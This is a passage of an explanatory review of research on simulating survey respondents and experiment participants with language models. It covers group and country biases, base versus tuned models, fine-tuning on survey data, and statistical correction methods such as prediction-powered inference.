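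Which groups a model predicts worst depends partly on the method. Pew's twins were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) had models forecast how groups would answer political questions. The forecasts underestimated how much members of a group agree with one another, most for liberals and least for very conservative people, and more for White Americans than for the other racial group in the comparison.

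Differences between countries can be larger. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had four models predict how 64,000 people in 64 countries rated their own well-being. The models captured broad patterns, such as well-being's link with income and health, but were less accurate in countries with little presence in the training data. Well-being isn't a preference, but Qu and Wang found a similar result for opinions in an earlier study, *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation*. ChatGPT did better for Western, English-speaking and developed countries.

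Naming the country in the prompt only partly solves the problem. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models asked to answer as a "typical person" answered like people in Catholic European countries. Naming another country moved the answers towards that country's, but not far enough. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title from European Social Survey data.

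Language probably explains some of these differences. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o's answers with the values of different countries in the World Values Survey. The amount of digital material in a country's language accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in how well the model matched that country's values. The error rate was more than five times higher for some languages than for others. But countries whose languages have little online material also tend to be poorer and further from Western values, so the correlation alone can't show that more text would fix the errors.

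### Training text, tuning or the assistant's character

These errors could come from the text a model learns from, from the answers that instruction tuning rewards, or from the assistant's character influencing how it plays a role. If the text is responsible, a base model should make the error too, and a tuned model should make it in forecasts as well as in role-play. If tuning is responsible, the base model should not make the error. If the assistant's character is responsible, the tuned model should make the error mainly when it plays a role.

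*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) made these comparisons with three pairs of base and tuned models. The models answered 59 Pew questions about the economy for the US public and six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants. When role-playing, the models gave free-text interview answers, which another model sorted into the survey's options. The table shows the error as total variation distance, in per cent.

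| Model | Role-play, base | Role-play, tuned | Forecast, base | Forecast, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 26.3 | 45.8 | 23.6 | 21.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.8 | 37.2 | 27.8 | 28.5 |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 32B | 27.4 | 42.7 | 22.3 | 18.5 |

Tuning made role-play much worse but improved forecasts in two of the three pairs. The tuned models therefore still had information about public opinion that they didn't use in role-play. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a tuned model plays an assistant who is playing the respondent, so that one character shapes every answer. They acknowledge a simpler possibility, that tuning just narrows the range of outputs.

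Despite their advantage, the base models' role-play was hardly better than a guess by this measure, since an equal split between the options would have had an error of 27.1 per cent. They were more useful for comparing groups. The differences between their simulated groups were about 70 per cent as large as the real ones, while the tuned models' differences were roughly twice as large as the real ones.

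The table also doesn't give the direction of these errors, so it can't show whether the assistant's character causes a political lean or a preference for desirable answers. Chapala and colleagues provide some evidence that the character contributes to the preference for desirable answers, since asking about the respondent in the third person reduced the gap in two of their three models.

The assistant's character can't fully explain the excess rationality, because GPT-4o also made this error when it forecast other people's choices. Liu and colleagues suggest that editing is part of the cause, since it removes many of the writers' mistakes from books and articles before publication. Tuning, which Aher and colleagues suspected of causing excess knowledge, isn't the only cause of it. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), base models also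 have difficulty leaving out what a persona wouldn't know. They reproduce many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people make them.

Training text and tuning probably both contribute to the political lean. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a study by Ceron and colleagues, which found that the political content in the English data used for both stages of training was mostly left-leaning. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews research in which tuned models leaned further left than their base versions. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that training a model to behave well inevitably produces such a lean.

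Some of the measured lean may also depend on who seems to be asking. In the 2026 audit of six models, answers moved to the right when the prompt presented the questioner as a conservative Republican. Tuning that rewards agreement with the user would explain this shift more easily than a fixed political character would.

A more decisive test would give matched base and tuned models the same questions, once as role-play and once as a forecast, and record the direction of each error. For some of the questions, the desirable answer would need to be the conservative one. Researchers can run this test only on models whose base versions are public, which excludes the strongest commercial ones.

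## Using real answers to train the model or correct its predictions

Researchers who have some answers from real people can use them to reduce a model's errors in two ways. They can fine-tune the model on those answers, which changes the model itself and so may improve its predictions for questions nobody has asked yet. They can also correct the model's estimate statistically, without changing the model, by measuring its average error on the people who answered and subtracting that error. This correction applies only to the question those people answered.

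### What the model learns to predict

Some researchers fine-tune a model on individual answers. Each training example describes one person and one question, and training raises the probability the model gives to that person's answer. Others fine-tune on the distribution of a group's answers. Each example describes a group, such as people who live in the southern United States, and training moves the model's probability for each answer towards the percentage of the group that gave it.

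In principle, both kinds of training lead to the same probabilities. If 60 of 100 people with identical profiles answer "yes", a model trained on their individual answers scores best by giving "yes" a probability of 60 per cent. A model trained only on the group's most common answer would learn to predict "yes" every time.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained on group distributions. Their training penalty was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

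D = Σ p ln(p ÷ q)

where p is the share of the group that chose an option, q is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over the options. Suppose a group splits 60 to 40. A model that predicts 90 to 10 gets a penalty of 0.31, while one that predicts 30 to 70 gets 0.19, although both are off by 30 points. The penalty is higher for the first because it gives very little probability to an answer that many people chose. Training therefore discourages the overconfidence that makes simulated people agree too much.

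How well a fine-tuned model scores depends on what is new in the test. The easiest test is predicting how new people will answer questions the model trained on, because the model can learn the usual answers. New questions from a study it trained on are harder, and new studies are harder still. A company that wants to predict answers to a question it has never asked should look only at tests on new questions, preferably from surveys the model didn't train on.

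### Training on opinion surveys

Suh and colleagues trained four open models on how 22 groups of Americans answered 3,229 questions from Pew surveys. They tested the models on about 500 questions from other Pew surveys and 133 from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between the predicted and real distributions of answers for two of the models.

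| Source of the prediction | Pew | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split between options | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

After fine-tuning, the small Llama 2 model predicted the answers better than a prompted model ten times its size. The larger model improved on both surveys, so it had learned more than the style of Pew's questions. Its predictions were still about three times as far from the real answers as another human sample's answers were.

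### Training on experiments

Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned language models on individual answers from experiments. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 American studies. They trained on 170 of the studies and tested on the other 40. According to the published paper, the best model's predictions were 36 per cent closer to the distributions of human answers than before fine-tuning, and 15 per cent closer than GPT-4o's.

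The preprint reported these gains as 26 and 13 per cent, but the starting point was weak. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model's distance from the human distributions was 0.205, slightly worse than the 0.203 of an equal split. Fine-tuning reduced the distance to 0.151.

The same training lowered the accuracy of Qwen's predictions about individuals from 72.9 to 69.5 per cent. Zhang and Ma found the same trade-off when they adjusted digital twins' answers to resemble the human distribution.

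Kolluri and colleagues used a different method, which raised individual accuracy to 74.0 per cent. They gave the model pairs of answers to the same question, one from the person described and one from somebody with a different profile, and trained it to prefer the first. This method improved the predicted distributions of answers less, to a distance of 0.181 from the real ones. Researchers therefore have to decide before training whether predicting individuals or distributions matters more.

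The preprint also compares several kinds of test, using Llama 3 8B. The last column shows the distance between the human answers and a random resample of them.

| What was new in the test | Before fine-tuning | After | Equal split | Resampled human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole study | 0.219 | 0.153 | 0.203 | 0.125 |
| The question asked | 0.224 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.086 |
| The version of the situation | 0.219 | 0.063 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

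The improvement was largest, at 71 per cent, when the model had trained on answers to the same question under other versions of the situation. Most experiments change people's answers only a little, so copying the answers from the other versions might also predict well. A stricter test would use that as the baseline. The measure also scores each version separately, so the results don't show whether the predicted treatment effects became more accurate.

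Fine-tuning a model on one subject may not help with another. Brand and colleagues found that training on laptop choices made some valuations of tablets worse. A person's own answers are more relevant, but there are seldom enough of them to train a whole model. *Aplaud* describes a compromise in which everyone shares one fine-tuned model and each person gets a small set of adjustments to it. With 20 to 40 answers per person, training these adjustments takes one or two minutes on a single data-centre processor.

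### A model of European groups

Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, points out that earlier studies mainly compared fine-tuned models with other language models and simple guesses, and adds a statistical baseline. Imam fine-tuned an open model on more than 12 million published answer distributions for groups in about 40 European countries. The model receives a question's national result and predicts how a group differs from it. If 40 per cent of a country supports a policy, the model might predict 44 per cent for people under 30.

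The statistical baseline starts from the same national result and adds the group's typical difference on earlier questions with the same answer format. Of 382 group differences too large to be sampling noise, the fine-tuned model got the direction right for 84 per cent and the baseline for 77 per cent.

Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, given the same information and some examples, scored 83 and 81 per cent, a statistical tie with the fine-tuned model. They answered in whole percentages and often repeated the national figure exactly, and Imam counted those answers as half right. When they predicted a difference from that figure, they were right about as often as the fine-tuned model.

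The Claude models did better than the fine-tuned model on questions whose wording was new. The error, measured by total variation distance, was 3.7 per cent for Opus 5, 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 4.7 per cent for the fine-tuned model.

All these errors are small because the models start from the real national result. On another 278 questions, using the national figure as the prediction for every group gave an error of 5.6 per cent, and the fine-tuned model reduced this to 4.5 per cent. The model therefore improved the placement of about one answer in a hundred, and it needs results from a national survey to do so.

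For surveys conducted after the underlying model's release, an even simpler method had an error of 4.1 per cent, compared with 4.6 per cent for the fine-tuned model. Most of the questions had been asked before, so the method added each group's last known difference from the national figure to the new national figure. On a transport operator's survey, adjusting the reference figures with an earlier version of the model made them less accurate.

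Imam founded Bineric AI, which develops a commercial simulation platform around this model. The company hasn't released the model or its training data, and Imam doesn't name the data sources, so other researchers can't reproduce the results.

### Correcting an average with a few real answers

Statistical correction can give a valid estimate even when the model predicts poorly. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate what share of a population supports a policy. A model predicts the probability that each of 10,000 people supports it, and these probabilities average 62 per cent. The researcher also surveys 500 other people from the same population and has the model predict their answers. Of these people, 54 per cent support the policy, while the model's predictions for them average 60 per cent.

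The model was therefore 0.06 too high for the people whose answers are known. If it makes the same average error for everyone else, the researcher can subtract it:

corrected estimate = 0.62 + (0.54 − 0.60) = 0.56

The same sum can start from the survey instead:

corrected estimate = 0.54 + (0.62 − 0.60) = 0.56

In this form, the model adjusts for a sample that happens to differ from the larger group. The model predicts slightly less support among the 500 respondents than in the larger group, so the estimate moves up by 0.02. A model that overestimated everyone's support by another 0.20 would give the same result, because the extra error would cancel out.

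Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. According to *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026), it builds on survey methods from the 1980s and 1990s that combined a human sample with predictions from simpler models.

For this method to work, the 500 respondents and the 10,000 other people must come from the same population. The model also must not have trained on the respondents' answers, or its error on them would look too small. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) stresses that the human sample also defines the population the estimate describes. If the 500 come from an opt-in poll full of careless respondents, the correction will pull the estimate towards those respondents' answers.

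### When the correction helps

A survey of 500 random people is already unbiased, so the model is useful only if it makes the estimate more precise. The researcher can control its influence with a weight w:

estimate = average answer + w × (average prediction for the others − average prediction for respondents)

At w = 0 the estimate is the survey result, 0.54, and at w = 1 it is the full correction, 0.56. Its variance, which measures how much the estimate would differ from one random sample to the next, is

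V(h − w × m) ÷ n + w² × V(m) ÷ N

where h is a person's answer, m is the model's prediction, V is the variance across people, n is the number of respondents and N is the number of people with only predictions. The survey alone has a variance of V(h) ÷ n. The correction helps when the first formula gives the smaller number.

In the example, the answers have a standard deviation of about 0.5. Suppose the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3. The table shows how many respondents a survey would need to reach the same precision without the model.

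| Correlation between predictions and answers | Survey alone | Full correction (w = 1) | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 500 | 760 | 761 |
| 0.4 | 500 | 557 | 590 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 439 | 520 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the full correction is worse than ignoring the model, because it adds more noise than information. In this example, it helps only when the correlation is above about 0.32. The best weight can't do worse than the survey alone, and it reduces the variance by

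r² ÷ (1 + n ÷ N)

where r is the correlation across people. Even with unlimited predictions, the reduction can't exceed r². At a correlation of 0.2, about the average that Peng and colleagues found for digital twins, the limit is 4 per cent.

Researchers must estimate the best weight from the human answers, and the estimate can be inaccurate when the sample is small. A full correction can overadjust when the model's signal is weak. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) therefore also tests weights fixed in advance.

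The same formula can help researchers plan a survey with many questions. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) notes that the uncertainty from the human sample depends on how much h − w × m varies. If it varies little for a question, fewer people need to answer that question, so researchers can assign more people to questions the model predicts badly.

### Dividing scarce answers between training and correction

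Researchers can't use the same answers both to train a model and to measure its error, so they have to divide them. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested both uses on three questions about what Americans had eaten in the past day, whether they lived better than their parents had, and how well they thought Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions. The simulations used GPT-4o mini and three small open models.

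Without correction, the simulated averages were off by 35 to 86 per cent on average, depending on the method. Simple baselines with no language model, such as random answers to the opinion questions, were off by 24 per cent. After correction with 100 human answers and a tuned weight, the average error was between 2.8 and 5.4 per cent for every method.

Most of that improvement came from the 100 people's answers. The tuned weights on the models' predictions averaged between 0.05 and 0.30, so the corrected estimates mostly followed the human answers. The predictions increased precision by at most 14 per cent, equivalent to 14 more human answers, and the best method's average gain was 7 per cent. With full weight on the predictions, every method gave less precise estimates than the human answers alone.

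Krsteski and colleagues then divided 1,000 answers to the food question between fine-tuning and correction. The error was lowest when they used 20 per cent of the answers for fine-tuning. It averaged 1.2 per cent when they used 20 per cent or less for fine-tuning, and 3.0 per cent when they used 60 per cent or more. They recommend keeping most answers for correction, but caution that the best split will vary with the data.

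For estimating a single average, fine-tuning may not justify setting aside even 200 of 1,000 answers. When Krsteski and colleagues used up to a fifth of the answers for training, precision rose by about 0.3 per cent. That gain appears to be relative to the answers left for correction. If so, the remaining 800 answers gave about as much precision as 802 would have without fine-tuning, and the researcher would have done better to use all 1,000 directly. Fine-tuning makes more sense when the model will also answer follow-up questions, and for that purpose they recommend using all the answers for training.

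A correction that makes a model's estimates accurate for the whole population can make them less accurate for a particular group. In the food survey, applying the overall correction reduced the error for six of seven groups but raised it from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent for women. If a model's estimates are too high for men and about right for women, subtracting its average error makes the estimate for women too low.

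This kind of correction also leaves each simulated person's answer as wrong as before. *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing* (Jiang and Liu, 2026) tries to correct the individual answers. Jiang and Liu ask the model the same question several times, then train a small separate program to predict the real answer from the model's replies, the question and the person's profile. Compared with the uncorrected model, this reduced the error for individuals by 24 per cent on the Twin-2K-500 data and 27 per cent on a set of Pew questions. Unlike prediction-powered inference, the method doesn't guarantee an unbiased average.

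### Correcting experiments and digital twins

Researchers can correct an estimate of a treatment effect much as they would correct an average. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka consider experiments that randomly assign every participant to a version of the situation but record only some participants' answers. The model predicts answers for everyone.

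Suppose the recorded answers differ by 10 percentage points between two versions. The model predicts a difference of 24 points for the same people and 20 points for all participants. With full weight, the corrected effect is

10 + (20 − 24) = 6 points

The model greatly overestimates the effect, but the overestimate appears in both predicted differences and cancels out on average, so it doesn't bias the result. Van Loon and Kanopka derive a family of such estimates that are unbiased even in small samples. They also provide software that helps researchers choose among them and divide a budget between human answers and predictions.

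The gain in precision again depends on predicting differences between people. In an experiment, the model has to predict who will answer higher or lower than others who saw the same version. Wang and colleagues measured this in their study of when digital twins can reduce the need for human answers. For twelve comparisons from the Twin-2K-500 data, they subtracted the average for each version from both the real answers and the twins' answers, then correlated the remainders. The median correlation was 0.028. The highest was 0.26, which could reduce the variance by at most 6.7 per cent.

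Twins can reproduce an effect and still be useless for this purpose. One experiment tested framing, where different descriptions of the same outcomes change people's choices. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for twins, but the correlation between twins' and people's answers within each version was 0.003. In the experiment with the highest correlation, the twins' effect went in the opposite direction from people's.

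Wang and colleagues also tested whether twins could make up for the missing participants in a study that had recruited only 90 per cent of its planned sample. This would require an r² above 0.1, or a correlation above about 0.32. They simulated the shortfall 500 times for each comparison, using the studies' actual sizes, and the twins never made up for it.

GPT-4.1 mini generated these twins, and many of the tasks had little to do with the personal information in the prompts. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a second test with six models, including GPT-5.4, on how Democrats and Republicans view each other, where party was directly relevant. GPT-5.4's average correlation was 0.22, but no model reduced the variance by more than 6.9 per cent, even with a weight estimated from the full human sample.

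The twins that Park and colleagues built from interviews and survey answers are more promising. On the ordered scales of the General Social Survey, the twins' answers had a correlation of 0.64 with people's real answers. With a correlation that high, combining the twins' predictions with answers from 500 respondents could give an estimate as precise as one from nearly 850 respondents alone. But to get the full gain, the researcher would also need a large pool of people who had given the interviews and survey answers but not answered the new question. A firm with a permanent panel might have such a pool, but for a researcher starting from nothing, it would be cheaper to ask more people the new question.

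### Resemblance or correction

Hullman and colleagues use these methods to criticise a common argument for replacing people with models. Researchers show that a model's answers resemble human ones in some studies, then trust its answers in a related study where they have no human data. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation and argue that it can't support a confirmatory study, which tests a hypothesis stated in advance.

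Their argument requires two conditions for substitution to be valid, one of which is that the model's training data must not include the test situations or others like them. A researcher can avoid this requirement by listing every situation of interest and testing the model on a random selection.

The other condition is that the model's errors must not bias the researcher's estimate. Even an accurate model can fail to meet this condition. For example, errors that cancel out in a national figure can still distort the gap between the parties. Hullman and colleagues cite a test by Naoki Egami and others in which a model's labels were 90 per cent accurate. Regression estimates from those labels were biased by about 30 per cent, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

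To check the second condition, researchers need human answers to the question they are studying. With those answers, they can correct the predictions and don't have to assume the errors are harmless.

Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that correction has brought only modest gains. In one study of moral dilemmas, combining 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 predictions gave estimates no more precise than 11,275 human decisions alone would have given. They also ask whether a researcher with enough human answers to measure the model's error reliably would be just as satisfied with those answers alone. In many studies the researcher probably would be, but a gain of a tenth can justify the extra work when each participant is expensive.

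Researchers who use simulation for exploration can accept most of this criticism, because they don't treat simulated results as findings. Suh and colleagues propose using predictions to pilot a survey, identify groups that need a larger sample and test the analysis before collecting data. Stanford HAI's *social science moves in silico* reports that Jacy Anthis, who has reviewed studies comparing models with human participants, is optimistic because even rough methods have produced promising results. Anthis acknowledges that the models' answers can be biased and too uniform, and the models don't generalise well to new settings.

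Hullman and colleagues agree that exploration is less risky, but they doubt that it always saves effort. When few of the effects researchers look for are real, a simulation that finds effects everywhere does little to narrow the search. They point to the replications by Cui, Li and Zhou, where models reproduced up to 81 per cent of real main effects but also found significant effects in up to 83 per cent of cases where people had shown none. If 10 of 100 ideas were right, a simulation with those rates would support about 8 of the right ideas and 75 of the wrong ones. Only about a tenth of the supported ideas would be right, about the same as if the researcher had picked at random.

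That calculation uses the highest figure for each rate and assumes that researchers select ideas by statistical significance. Ranking ideas by the size of the predicted effect should work better, since GPT-4's predictions were strongly correlated with the real effects in the survey experiments. But the simulation will still rank some good ideas too low, and researchers who test only the top-ranked ideas won't find out which ones. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories report both how they used simulations and what they later found with human participants, so that others can learn how reliable such rankings are. Testing a few low-ranked ideas on people would also show how many good ones the simulation misses.

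The disagreement is sharper over people whom researchers can't survey. Hullman and colleagues describe proposals to simulate small minorities, elites and people from the past. Researchers can still correct predictions about a small minority if they can recruit some of its members. If nobody asked a question in 1950, researchers have no human answers to correct the simulation with, so they have to infer its accuracy from questions that people did answer at the time.
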